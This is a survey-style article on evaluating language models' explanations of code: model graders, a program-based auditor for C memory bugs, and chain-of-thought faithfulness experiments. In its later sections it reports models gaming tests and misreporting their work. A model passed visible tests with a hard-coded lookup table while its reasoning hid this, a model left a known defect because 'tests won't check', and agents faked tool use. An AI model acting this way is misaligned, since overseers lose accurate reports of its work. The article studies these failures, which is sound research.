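The measure, balanced F1, combines the share of wrong steps that the grader flags with the share of sound steps that it doesn't flag. It is low if either share is low, so a grader can't score well by flagging every step or none. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5.

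When Opus flagged a step as wrong, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps. Its balanced F1 implies that it also flagged about 10% of the sound ones. Better graders reduce the problem of combining steps but don't remove it. If Opus's mistakes on sound steps were independent, a rule that every step must pass would reject about 61% of sound solutions with nine steps.

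Wang and colleagues tried to improve on single graders with a jury of models. Each model independently lists the defects it finds, linking each defect to a numbered step and rating its severity from neutral to fatal. The models then debate the list, or another model merges their findings. A jury of three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b beat Opus, Sonnet and Gemini, at 8% to 16% of the cost of Opus. A rule for combining steps could also use the severity labels to reject a chain for one fatal defect but not for one minor slip.

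In the comparison, a grader gets credit for flagging the right step, whatever reason it gives. A jury that flags step 3 but misidentifies the error gets the same credit as one that identifies it correctly. There is some evidence that the reasons are useful. When a model retried problems after the jury had found defects, it got 71.2% right when shown only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when also shown the diagnosis. Checking the diagnoses directly would give stronger evidence.

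Even a grader that often misjudges individual chains may be good enough for comparing models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on planning experiments, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded how well models reasoned about what an experiment would show. For individual chains, their average scores had a correlation of 0.675 with one researcher's scores. When they compared ten models by average score, the correlations with two chemists' rankings were 0.86 and 0.92. Averaging cancels out random mistakes but not a bias that consistently favours one model.

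### Bias and agreement

Such biases are common. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite research showing that model graders tend to favour their own writing and that leading models often make the same mistakes. This matters for CodeRQ-Bench, where GPT-4o wrote more than half of the reasoning chains and the smaller GPT-4o-mini graded them. Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between graders' errors as a separate part of reliability. It also tests whether a grader favours longer replies or changes its verdict when the order of two replies is reversed.

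Graders can also mistake a description of work for the work itself. *OmniStepBench* (2026) reports 143 cases in which a model grader gave an AI agent credit that the record of its actions didn't support. In some, the agent had written text that looked like tool use without using a tool. An explanation of `last_index` could similarly include the claim "I ran the function on [3, 5, 3] and it returned 2," when the real result is 0. A grader that doesn't run the function may take this claim as strong evidence.

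Model graders can agree with one another and still differ from human judgment. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three model graders agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but their scores matched the human consensus poorly. Model graders don't always agree strongly, either. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a study by Chou in which model graders of code quality agreed only moderately and the attitude expressed in the prompt strongly affected their marks.

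A model's agreement with itself doesn't help much either. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared self-consistency with how often models repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on a medical exam. This pattern held only across models; a model's consistency on a particular medical concept did not predict its mistakes on that concept. With ten models, the study is fairly weak evidence that consistency does harm, but it is a good reason not to treat consistency as a sign of accuracy.

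If researchers know how often a grader errs, they can correct for it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends a formula from medical testing called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If a grader flags a share *q* of all explanations, catches a share *s* of the faulty ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound ones, then

true share of faulty explanations = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose a grader flags 30% of explanations as faulty, and a check against human labels shows that it catches 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The true share of faulty explanations is then (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 40%. This corrects only the total and doesn't identify which explanations the grader misjudged. It also assumes that the error rates stay the same on new explanations, which is doubtful if they come from a different model or concern harder code.

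The formula works badly when *s* and *f* are close. On CodeRQ-Bench, the three early graders together flagged 37% of the incorrect chains and 34% of the correct ones. The denominator would be about 0.03, so a change of one percentage point in the share of chains flagged would move the estimate by about 30 points.

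## Checking explanations against the code by program

Model graders often miss what an explanation leaves out, and fluent prose can mislead them. A program can compare some claims directly with the source code. Hu and colleagues built the Carnegie Mellon auditor on this idea. It is called VERA, as is an unrelated tool, the Irvine grader by Li and colleagues. The auditor has the model under test fill in a form, then checks most of it by program.

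### The right verdict about the wrong line

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a C function that removes an entry from a cache. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```c
void evict_entry(cache_t *cache, int key) {
    entry_t *e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
    if (!e) return;
    cache_remove(cache, key);      /* removes entry e */
    if (--e->refs == 0) {
        free(e->name);
        free(e);
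        audit_log("evicted %d: %s", key, e->name);
    }
}
```

Here `e` points to the entry, and `e->refs` counts how many parts of the program still use it. When the count reaches zero, the function frees the entry's name and then the entry itself, which makes their memory available for other uses. The next line reads `e->name` to write a log message, so the program reads memory it has already freed, a bug called a use-after-free. MITRE's *CWE-416*, part of a public catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that another part of the program may already be using the same memory, so a read can leak its data and a write can corrupt it. In some cases an attacker can run their own code. Writing the log message before freeing the name and the entry would fix the function.

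The comment beside `cache_remove` is out of date. The function deletes the key from an index but frees nothing. The model relied on the comment, concluded that `cache_remove` had freed the entry, and reported the next line, which reads `e->refs`, as the use-after-free. Its verdict of "vulnerable" was right, and a model grader accepted the explanation. But a developer who trusted the explanation might move the call to `cache_remove` further down and leave the faulty log message in place.

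Models also accept other false statements about code without checking them. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions along with notes from an analysis program, some of them deliberately false. Notes falsely stating that a safety check existed lowered the detection rate for real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes falsely stating that a check was missing did much less harm, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

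### From claims to a conclusion

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, define a correct explanation by two conditions:

code ⇒ claims

claims ⇒ conclusion

The arrow means that if the left side holds, the right side must hold too. Explanation A breaks only the upper condition, because its claim about the loop in `last_index` is false, while Explanation B breaks only the lower one, because its verdict is unsupported. The explanation of the cache function also breaks only the upper condition, since reading `e->refs` would be a use-after-free if `cache_remove` did free the entry.

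Sistla and colleagues have a model translate an explanation into formal facts, such as "the value of `x` at line 3 flows to `y` at line 7". A logic program then tests whether the facts lead to the conclusion. Sistla and colleagues leave checking the facts against the code to future work. Hu and colleagues partly check both whether the facts match the code and whether they lead to the conclusion.

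In both systems, an unreliable model produces the argument and a more reliable program checks it. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) traces this division to proof-carrying code, a method from 1997 in which a small program checks a certificate from an untrusted producer.

### The structured record

A program can't easily check ordinary prose, so Hu and colleagues define each type of vulnerability as a series of changes in the state of a piece of memory. Memory starts out as null, becomes allocated when the program requests it, and becomes freed when the program gives it up. They can then define three flaws precisely:

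- A use-after-free is any access to memory in the freed state.
- A double free is an attempt to free memory that is already in the freed state.
- A memory leak occurs when the program loses its last pointer to memory that is still allocated.

The model under test reports its analysis in a record with four parts. For the cache function, the record contained the following.

| Part | What the model entered |
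|---|---|
| Scope | One pointer, `e`, initially allocated. `cache_lookup` allocates it, `cache_remove` frees it, and `e->refs` reads it. |
| State changes along each path | If `e` is not null, `cache_remove` changes it from allocated to freed. The function then reads `e->refs`. |
| Property checks | Use-after-free found |
| Verdict | Vulnerable |

The mistaken claim about `cache_remove` is now a table entry instead of a phrase in a paragraph. The record also makes it easy to see that the model never listed the two real calls to `free`.

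### Eight stages for eight kinds of failure

The auditor checks the record in eight stages, each aimed at one kind of failure.

| Stage | Failure it looks for | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The record invents or omits variables or operations, or gives a wrong initial state | Program |
| Assumptions | A claim about other functions or project conventions has no support in the code | Model |
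| Paths | A step belongs to a path that the record never declared | Program |
| Dead code | A step relies on code that can never run | Program |
| Trace coverage | The record lists an operation on a variable but leaves it out of that variable's history | Program |
| State changes | An operation leads to the wrong state, or the steps are in the wrong order | Program |
| Aliases | Two pointers refer to the same memory, but the record gives them different states | Model |
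| Verdict | The verdict conflicts with the property checks or the state changes | Program, with one call to a model |

Three stages catch the mistake about the cache function. In the scope stage, a parser breaks the source code into its grammatical parts and finds two calls to `free` and a read of `e->name`, none of which appears in the record. In the assumptions stage, a language model looks for evidence that `cache_remove` frees the entry and finds none. The state-changes stage rejects the change from allocated to freed because nothing in the code shows that `cache_remove` frees memory.

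The trace-coverage stage compares the model's trace only with the operations the model listed, so it does not report the missing calls to `free` again. The verdict stage would not reject the record either, because the record's parts agree with one another, so checking consistency alone would have missed this error.

The auditor reports major errors if any stage finds a definite failure. It gives only a warning when the code is not enough to confirm or refute a claim, for example because the slice leaves out the function the claim is about. This distinction matters because real projects often have their own functions for releasing memory. If `cache_remove` were defined elsewhere, the model might be right that it frees the entry, but the auditor could not verify this from the slice alone.

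### Testing the auditor with planted errors

Nobody has a large collection of vulnerability explanations with every reasoning error marked. Hu and colleagues therefore used mutation testing, in which researchers plant known faults and count how many a checker finds. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) had already applied the method to models that grade class diagrams, which show the types of object in a program and how they relate. A structured record makes errors easy to plant automatically, because a script can delete a step, reverse the verdict or refer to a path that does not exist.

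The test made 13 kinds of alteration, producing 2,768 altered records across five types of flaw: use-after-free, double free, memory leaks, null pointers and unreleased resources such as open files. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the original records. A stage's recall is the share of errors planted for it that it catches. Its false-positive rate is the share of records with an error planted for a different stage that it wrongly flags.

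Hu and colleagues compared the auditor with a version that used a language model at every stage. The table covers the six stages that the auditor runs mainly by program, and each range spans the five types of flaw.

| Stage | Auditor: recall | Auditor: false positives | GPT-4.1: recall | Mistral Large: recall | Mistral Large: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 53–68% | 0% | 53–75% | 98–100% | 0–2% |
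| Paths | 100% | 0% | 68–75% | 99–100% | 9–26% |
| Dead code | 44–91% | 0% | 20–35% | 100% | 15–22% |
| Trace coverage | 59–71% | 0% | 10–44% | 94–100% | 0–1% |
| State changes | 100% | 1–5% | 0–50% | 100% | 0–1% |
| Verdict | 100% | 0–2% | 86–100% | 89–100% | 14–19% |

The auditor found every planted error in paths, state changes and verdicts, with few or no false positives. It missed roughly a third or more of the scope and trace-coverage errors, partly because the scope check counts only explicit calls to known memory functions as definite operations. The paper's text gives a recall of 91.5% for trace coverage, which doesn't match its table of results.

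Hu and colleagues conclude that the auditor matches or outperforms the all-model version on every stage it runs mainly by program. That is true for most stages against GPT-4.1, but Mistral did much better than the auditor on scope and trace coverage, with almost no false positives. This result may overstate Mistral's accuracy, because it may tend to report missing steps whether or not there are any. When it graded ordinary prose explanations stage by stage, it reported missing steps in 97% of them.

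The auditor calls a language model to look for hidden assumptions and alias errors, so its recall depends on which model it uses. With GPT-4.1, it caught 20% to 47% of planted assumptions and 17% to 33% of alias errors. With Mistral, it caught 90% to 100% of the assumptions and 50% to 100% of the alias errors. The alias results probably come from very few cases, because many of the published rates match simple fractions such as 1/6 and 3/4.

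### How much the planted errors prove

Perfect recall on paths mostly confirms that the program works as designed, because one alteration makes a step refer to an undeclared path, which is the error the program checks for.

The low false-positive rates also result partly from the test's design. Hu and colleagues planted errors mainly in records that the auditor had already passed. A fixed program that found no errors in a record will usually find none in the unaltered parts when it checks them again. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often the auditor rejects sound reasoning in ordinary use. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about financial audits, where recall on planted violations does not measure unsupported findings.

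A 2014 study of conventional software, cited in the same paper, gives some reason to expect results on planted errors to carry over to natural ones. It found that finding planted faults correlated with finding real ones. But the evidence from model graders is less encouraging, because ReCEval's scores tracked planted errors much better than they tracked human ratings of model-written chains.

To show that their planted errors resemble natural ones, Hu and colleagues asked three models to list the flaws in 3,000 unaltered records, without telling them the eight categories. The models reported 41,365 errors, and all but 21 fitted the categories. This is good evidence that the categories cover what goes wrong in such records, but weaker evidence about prose explanations, because a grader reading a form is likely to describe errors in terms of the form's fields.

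The mix of errors also differed. About nine in ten of the reported path errors were vague conditions for taking a path, such as "in some cases". Hu and colleagues describe the path stage as checking for undeclared paths instead, and they do not explain how a program that compares path labels would recognise a vague condition.

### Errors behind right and wrong verdicts

Hu and colleagues then audited about 9,300 usable records from six models and compared error rates between records with correct verdicts and records with incorrect ones. They left out the assumptions and alias stages because the auditor was unreliable on them.

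| Stage | Records with an error, correct verdict | Records with an error, incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 51% | 48% |
| Paths | 23% | 22% |
| Dead code | 0% | 0% |
| Trace coverage | 31% | 31% |
| State changes | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict | 64% | 59% |

The rates differ by at most five percentage points, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that models are often right for the wrong reasons. Guessing could explain part of this result, since a model that guesses correctly may reason no better than one that answers incorrectly. In their earlier test of prose explanations, the models did little better than chance.

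But the same pattern would appear if the auditor were detecting something unrelated to the quality of the reasoning, such as untidy form-filling. The auditor also reports errors in almost every record, which does little to separate good reasoning from bad. In one comparison, it and a model grader both reported an error in 91% of cases, so the auditor's own rate must be at least that high. Lu and colleagues, who checked only the root cause, found that right verdicts came with correct reasoning far more often than wrong verdicts did.

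The high failure rate at the verdict stage is especially surprising because it implies that most records contradict themselves. Some clearly do. In one, Sonnet 5 set a pointer to null and read through it in the next step, but reported no null-pointer flaw. Hu and colleagues report no human check of a sample of the errors found in natural records, so readers cannot tell how many of the other failures are as clear as this one.

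Hu and colleagues also compared vulnerable functions with their patched versions. According to the results table, the verdict stage failed on both versions in 50% of pairs. If the failures were independent, the figure would be about 0.61 × 0.62 ≈ 38%, so errors tend to recur when the code is similar. The researchers conclude that models react to familiar patterns in the code instead of reasoning about the vulnerability, but a function that makes the form hard to fill in would also cause the same errors twice.

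### What the 86.8% measures

The paper compares the auditor with a holistic grader, which reads an explanation as a whole. The holistic grader found no errors in 86.8% of the cases where the auditor found some. Hu and colleagues call these false negatives, which is correct only if the auditor was right every time.

The two methods also assessed different texts. The auditor checked the structured record, while the grader read a separate prose explanation of the same function. If a model omitted a call to `free` from its record but mentioned it in the prose, the grader would be right to pass the prose.

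The figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own table of agreement. When GPT-4.1 was the grader, it and the auditor both reported errors in 32% of cases and disagreed in 61%. Even if the auditor was the one reporting an error in every disagreement, the grader would have missed at most

61 / (61 + 32) ≈ 66%.

The same calculation gives a maximum of 78% for DeepSeek and 59% for Mistral. The 86.8% may come from a different way of counting, but the paper doesn't describe one.

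The comparison does show how much a model grader's results depend on its instructions. The same graders reported far more errors when asked to work through the eight categories, and these results differed from their holistic judgments of the same prose in 57% to 76% of cases.

### Bad reasoning or a badly filled form

The scope stage requires the record to list every relevant kind of variable and operation in the code, even those unrelated to the suspected flaw. In the cache function, the missing calls to `free` were central to the mistake, but in a longer function, a model might leave out a pointer because it correctly decided the pointer didn't matter. A human reviewer would probably accept the omission, but the auditor would report a failure.

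Sistla and colleagues found that a valid explanation can still produce an incomplete formal record. Gemini 2.0 Flash explained 20 bugs involving uninitialised memory five times each, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. After a model translated the explanations into formal facts, the logic program could confirm only 18 of the 88. The translation often left out facts from the explanations. Repeating the translation five times and combining the results raised the number of confirmed explanations to 36.

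Their system returns "don't know" when facts are missing, so it doesn't treat an incomplete record as bad reasoning. The Carnegie Mellon auditor could similarly ask a follow-up question, such as "Does this function free `e` anywhere else?" A correct reply would suggest that the model had read the code properly but filled in the form carelessly.

The form may also make the reasoning worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that requiring structured output lowers accuracy for most open models, though hardly at all for recent closed ones. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that, in mathematics, the loss comes from making a model fill in a structure before it has finished reasoning. Both papers found that letting the model reason freely first recovers most of the loss, so a fair audit would let it do so before filling in the form.

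A sparse record can hide errors because it gives the auditor less to check. Nemotron 3 Nano failed to produce a usable record in 25% of attempts, but had the lowest rate of trace-coverage errors among the six models.

Despite these problems, a program could help most by finding omissions. In Liu and Gao's preliminary tests, DeepSeek's claims about the structure of small Python programs were right in all 337 cases, so a program that checked those claims had nothing to correct. When the model audited C and C++ code, its statements about individual lines were almost always correct too. Its errors were omissions and poor judgements. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were also the hardest errors for both people and model graders to spot. Graders detected 31% of them with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the types of error.

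### Where judgement is still needed

A program can determine whether a variable exists, whether one line comes before another, and whether two fields of a record conflict. It needs no reference explanation, but someone must first define each type of flaw as a series of states. This approach works well for memory, and Hu and colleagues expect it to extend to network connections, login sessions, and the like. It is less suited to `last_index`. A program could refute the claim that the loop skips the last element, but no general rule about states requires the function to return the last match instead of the first.

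Some claims also depend on code or conventions outside the slice. Sonnet 5 labeled one Linux function safe on the grounds that the kernel always passes it a valid pointer. That may be true, but it can't be confirmed from the slice. The problem is worse for unreleased resources, because ruling out a leak means checking every way the program could continue after the slice ends. The six models flagged 75% of the real leaks and 73% of the safe functions, so their verdicts barely distinguished the two.

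*VulnSAGE* (2026), a system for judging warnings from security scanners, divides each claim into a judgement about meaning, which the model makes, and premises about the program's structure, which a checker tests. For the cache function, the checker could confirm that `cache_remove` runs before the function reads `e->refs`, but the model might still have to judge whether `cache_remove` frees the entry. A claim can therefore pass every structural check and still be false.

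Asking a model to check such claims separately may help. Liu and Gao had a model compare each note with the code before the audit, then showed the auditing model which notes the code contradicted. On vulnerable functions with false assurances, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. Qwen-Plus improved from 78% to 84%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

Checking an explanation is not enough to show that code is safe. One run of a program can prove that a bug exists, but proving its absence requires ruling out every run that could trigger it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) therefore uses Frama-C/Eva, an analysis program that can provide such a guarantee. Analysing a whole project precisely is impractical, so a language model selects the relevant code and writes a harness, a small program that supplies the context the analysis needs. A bad harness could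 exclude the input that triggers the bug, so the system restricts how the harness sets up inputs and compares the harness with the data flow in the original warning. The system found one confirmed vulnerability that both model-based filtering and human reviewers had missed.

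## Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer

A rubric can show that an explanation of code is correct, but not that the model reached its answer that way. A model might decide that `last_index` is buggy because it resembles a familiar exercise, then write a correct explanation of the loop. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer, from validity, which is whether the steps are correct. Reasoning can accurately show what the model relied on and still contain incorrect steps.

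Lee and Hockenmaier point out that most papers use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between a text and its source or its own earlier steps. A rubric does measure that, so a high "faithfulness" score in a paper may be no evidence of where the answer came from.

### Correct reasoning and faithful reasoning

The table shows four ways a model could reach the right verdict on `last_index`, which returns the first match when it should return the last.

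| | The reasoning produced the verdict | Something else produced the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | The model works through [3, 5, 3], gets 0 instead of 2, and decides that the function is buggy. | The model recognises a stock exercise, settles on "buggy", and then writes the same explanation. |
| Faulty reasoning | The model misreads `range`, thinks that the loop skips the last element, and decides that the function is buggy. | The model sees a comment saying "fix this later", settles on "buggy", and makes up the claim about the last element. |

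A rubric can separate good written reasoning from bad, but no grader can tell by reading whether the reasoning produced the answer, because the text could be word for word the same either way. Finding out requires an experiment on the model.

### Planting a hint

In one common experiment, researchers ask a question twice, the second time with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue influenced it, and a faithful chain should mention the cue. For `last_index`, the cue could be a comment that a senior engineer has approved the function. If the verdict changes to "not buggy" and the chain covers only the loop, the chain has left out something that affected the verdict.

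In tests of this kind in 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models justified the suggested answers without mentioning the cue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites 2025 work by Chen, Benton and colleagues in which models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, got a similar result with three small open models, but they dispute what it means. Their hints were a professor's opinion, a tag in the question's metadata, and black squares beside the suggested answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought left out the hint at least 80% of the time, for every combination of model, hint and question set. They argue that a chain of thought compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it can omit a hint and still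 describe the rest of the process accurately.

To test this, they generated 128 chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. If *n* chains switched to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 10 chains, 2 of which mention the hint, the value is 0.2 for one chain and 0.53 for three. For the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 with 16 chains, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For the other two hints, extra chains made little difference.

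The 0.9 is limited reassurance because a developer normally reads one explanation, not 16. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so about 89% of the time. But Zaman and Srivastava have other evidence that a chain can affect the answer without mentioning the hint. When they replaced such chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings.

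### Misleading cues in code review

Code under review often comes with other information that can influence a model's judgment. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge the same functions with different notes attached. One note had two versions, which said that an automated analysis had marked the code as either safe or vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6's flagging rate on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions was 28 percentage points higher with the "vulnerable" note than with the "safe" one. On the 435 harmless counterparts, it was 32 points higher. GPT-5.2's rate on the vulnerable functions was 9 points lower with the "vulnerable" note.

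Across models and cues, detections and false alarms rose or fell together by almost the same amount, so the cues mostly changed how willing the models were to say "vulnerable". An earlier verdict is a legitimate reason to look harder, but a closer look should have made the models better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

GPT-5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe, both when told nothing about their author and when told that a junior developer had written them. It called them vulnerable when told that the author was a principal security engineer, but its explanation was right in two cases, partly right in two and clearly wrong in five. One function assumed that certain names were unique and crashed if they weren't. GPT-5.2 instead reported a dangling pointer that didn't exist.

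Shahriar and colleagues conclude that models invent reasons for verdicts that the cue produced. That fits the five wrong explanations well. The two right ones would pass a rubric, but a reader can't tell from the text whether the cue prompted a closer reading or the model chose the verdict and then found a true reason for it. The researchers also limited explanations to ten words, which left little room to mention the author, so the experiment doesn't show what a full chain of reasoning would have contained.

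### Changing the written steps

Researchers can also alter the chain. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains short, reworded them, replaced them with dots and inserted mistakes into them. In one problem, 30% of a population owned at least one television and 24% of those owned four or more, so the share owning at least four was 7.2%. The written 24% clearly affected the model's answer. After the researchers changed it to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%.

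Having the full chain of reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Without any chain, the model already got 82% to 96% of the science questions right, against 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed written steps much less for science.

Nwadike and colleagues turn this idea into a score, the intervention faithfulness rate. For each chain, researchers edit several steps that should affect the answer and record the share of edits that change it as expected. They then average these shares over all chains. If three of four edits change the answer as expected on one chain and one of two do on another, the rate is (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. For `last_index`, a suitable edit would change "returns at the first match" to "keeps the latest match". A model that relied on this step should then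 answer "not buggy".

The test is harder to interpret for code than for a sum done from memory. The function is still in the prompt, so a model may check the edited step against it, find that the step is false and ignore it. This lowers the score even though the reasoning is good.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), the largest experiment that includes code, has this difficulty. It inserted plausible but flawed reasoning at the start of the chains of thought of 12 open reasoning models, using 7,186 problems in seven subjects. A model counted as faithful on a problem if its replies with and without the insertion were both coherent, and if the insertion changed the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer. A reply that changed course counted as coherent only if it pointed out what was wrong with the earlier reasoning.

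| Subject | Faithful |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 24% |
| Mathematics | 28% |
| Legal decisions | 70% |
| All seven subjects | 50% |

Han and colleagues attribute the low scores for code and mathematics largely to silent corrections, in which a model abandons the flawed reasoning without saying so. These are a real defect for anyone who has to read the chain, but they are weaker evidence that the model's unaltered chains are unfaithful, since incoherence was comparatively rare when no flaw was inserted. Under the definition, a model also fails if it openly rejects the planted flaw and returns to its original conclusion, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed.

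The correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09 after adjusting for differences between models and subjects, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Some training methods also lowered faithfulness while accuracy stayed high.

Outsiders can't easily run these experiments on the leading commercial models because providers hide the raw chain of thought, and some use signatures to prevent edits. When Han and colleagues put the flawed reasoning into the conversation instead, models often treated it as the user's opinion rather than their own reasoning.

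### Whether hard tasks force models to use their steps

The algebra result suggests that written reasoning may be more faithful where it is most needed. Jia and Mu tested this by corrupting one step in a correct chain and having the model continue from there. Gemma 2 9B then gave a wrong final answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems.

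These sets differ in both difficulty and the type of error introduced. At first, only the grade-school problems had altered numbers, while the others had false statements in words, so the researchers swapped the error types. False statements led to wrong answers on 6.5% of the grade-school problems, while altered numbers did so on 64.5% of harder arithmetic problems. Difficulty therefore seems to matter far more than the type of error.

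None of these tasks involved code, and the models were small. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence from programming. Six reasoning models wrote programs for 100 tasks, and the researchers then removed steps from the successful reasoning chains. Small cuts often did no harm on standard tasks but did more damage on hard ones.

Whether a task is hard enough to require written reasoning depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks, probably because they could do more without writing anything down. A current model may immediately identify a bug that an older model had to trace line by line, which makes its written explanation less likely to be what produced the answer. Good results on an old benchmark are therefore a poor reason to trust the reasoning that accompanies them.

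### From a false claim to a faulty patch

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the link between reasoning and answer in ordinary programming work in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*. Four open models each attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which involves changes to real projects. Their reasoning contained an average of 191 checkable claims per attempt, and at least 9.6% of the claims were false.

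Of the 188 failed patches, 127 had a defect the researchers could trace to a false claim. For one of these patches, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to stop ordinary forum users from creating certain reserved tags. Its reasoning addressed whether capital letters mattered and concluded "Probably exact". But the forum converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so anyone could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED".

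The researchers then replayed each attempt up to the moment of submission and sent the model a message correcting the claim. It fixed the linked defect in 162 of 182 cases (89%), usually by changing a few lines. Only 21 of the corrections completed the task, partly because many patches had other defects.

Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the false claims caused the defects. The claims probably did in many cases, but the replay doesn't prove it. A message explaining how the forum stores tags could have led the model to fix the patch even if it had never considered how they were stored. A useful comparison would be to give the same information to models that made the same mistake without writing the false claim.

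The other 61 failures did not stem from such a claim. In one, DeepSeek-V3.2's plan correctly listed a function to move to a new file, but the model deleted the function from the old file and never added it to the new one. A rubric could pass that plan, and the passing score would not explain why the program broke.

False claims also appeared in 96.7% of the successful attempts. Often the model corrected itself later or the patch didn't depend on the claim. In the failed attempts, only about one false claim in 26 was directly linked to a defect. Counting every error, whether or not the answer depended on it, is therefore a poor way to judge whether the patch works.

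### What a score says about ability

One side of the dispute holds that a score for reasoning that may be unfaithful is poor evidence of a model's ability. If the model reached its verdict on `last_index` by recognizing a familiar exercise, a perfect explanation doesn't show that it would get an unfamiliar function right by reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning chains are often imperfectly faithful, but they think researchers should keep evaluating them, and should test and report faithfulness whenever they offer chains as evidence of reasoning. They accept rubrics as weaker evidence where no mechanical check of the steps exists.

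This demand is reasonable, but a correct explanation is still informative even if the model chose its verdict first. To name the right root cause in code it has never seen, a model has to work out the cause at some point. The explanation therefore shows that the model can explain code, which is worth measuring, but we still don't know whether it uses that ability when it decides.

The ability to detect vulnerabilities and the ability to explain them may be related. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), human reviewers scored explanations from 0 to 2, and the models that were worse at detecting vulnerabilities also explained them wrongly more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a zero for correctness in 1.2% of cases, against 6.8% for GPT-4.1 Mini. But some of this relationship is automatic, because a model that identifies the wrong vulnerability does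 badly on both measures.

The opposing argument is based on the needs of a developer who has to act on a bug report. If the report describes a function that reads memory after freeing it, the developer needs that description to be true, whatever led the model to write it. Whether the explanation produced the verdict or was added afterward doesn't change how useful a correct one is or how harmful a false one is. Accordingly, the Carnegie Mellon auditor built by Hu and colleagues checks explanations without requiring information about how the model reached its verdict.

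### Which uses depend on faithfulness

Judging a bug report, choosing between two explanations for a student, and correcting a false claim before a coding agent submits its patch don't require faithfulness. In each case the text itself is the product, so a rubric score can be useful if the grader is accurate.

Someone who reads a model's correct account of a loop and expects the model to handle similar loops is assuming that the account describes how the model works. Intervention tests can support that assumption, but a more direct way to test the prediction is to check whether models with high rubric scores on one set of programs also do well on altered or unfamiliar ones. If they do, the score is a useful predictor even if the reason is unknown.

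Faithfulness matters most for monitoring a model's intentions, because the model may not write down what the monitor is looking for. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a coding experiment in which Gemma 3 4B learned to pass the visible tests with a lookup table. For `last_index`, that would mean returning 2 whenever the input is the value 3 and the list [3, 5, 3], without searching the list. Such programs failed hidden tests, but the chains of thought often contained only generic remarks about debugging. A rubric might mark those remarks down as vague, but it wouldn't reveal the lookup table.

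A chain of thought sometimes reveals a shortcut. In one of the successful attempts that Wang and colleagues studied, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left a known defect in place, reasoning that "tests won't check", and the tests missed it. An admission like this is worth acting on even if the model's chains are often incomplete. A chain with no such admission is reassuring only if experiments have shown that the model usually mentions the shortcuts it takes.

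## Training models on scores for their reasoning

Developers can use scores for reasoning to train models as well as to compare them. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and a grader gives each attempt a number called a reward. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### What a reward for the verdict teaches

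A reward that depends only on the answer also reinforces lucky answers. The three systems described below all use a method called GRPO, which has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts. Each attempt gets an advantage,

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*,

where *r* is its reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

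Suppose a model analyzes a vulnerable function eight times. It names the right root cause once, reports a vulnerability for the wrong reason three times, and calls the function safe four times. Each success scores +1 and each failure −1.

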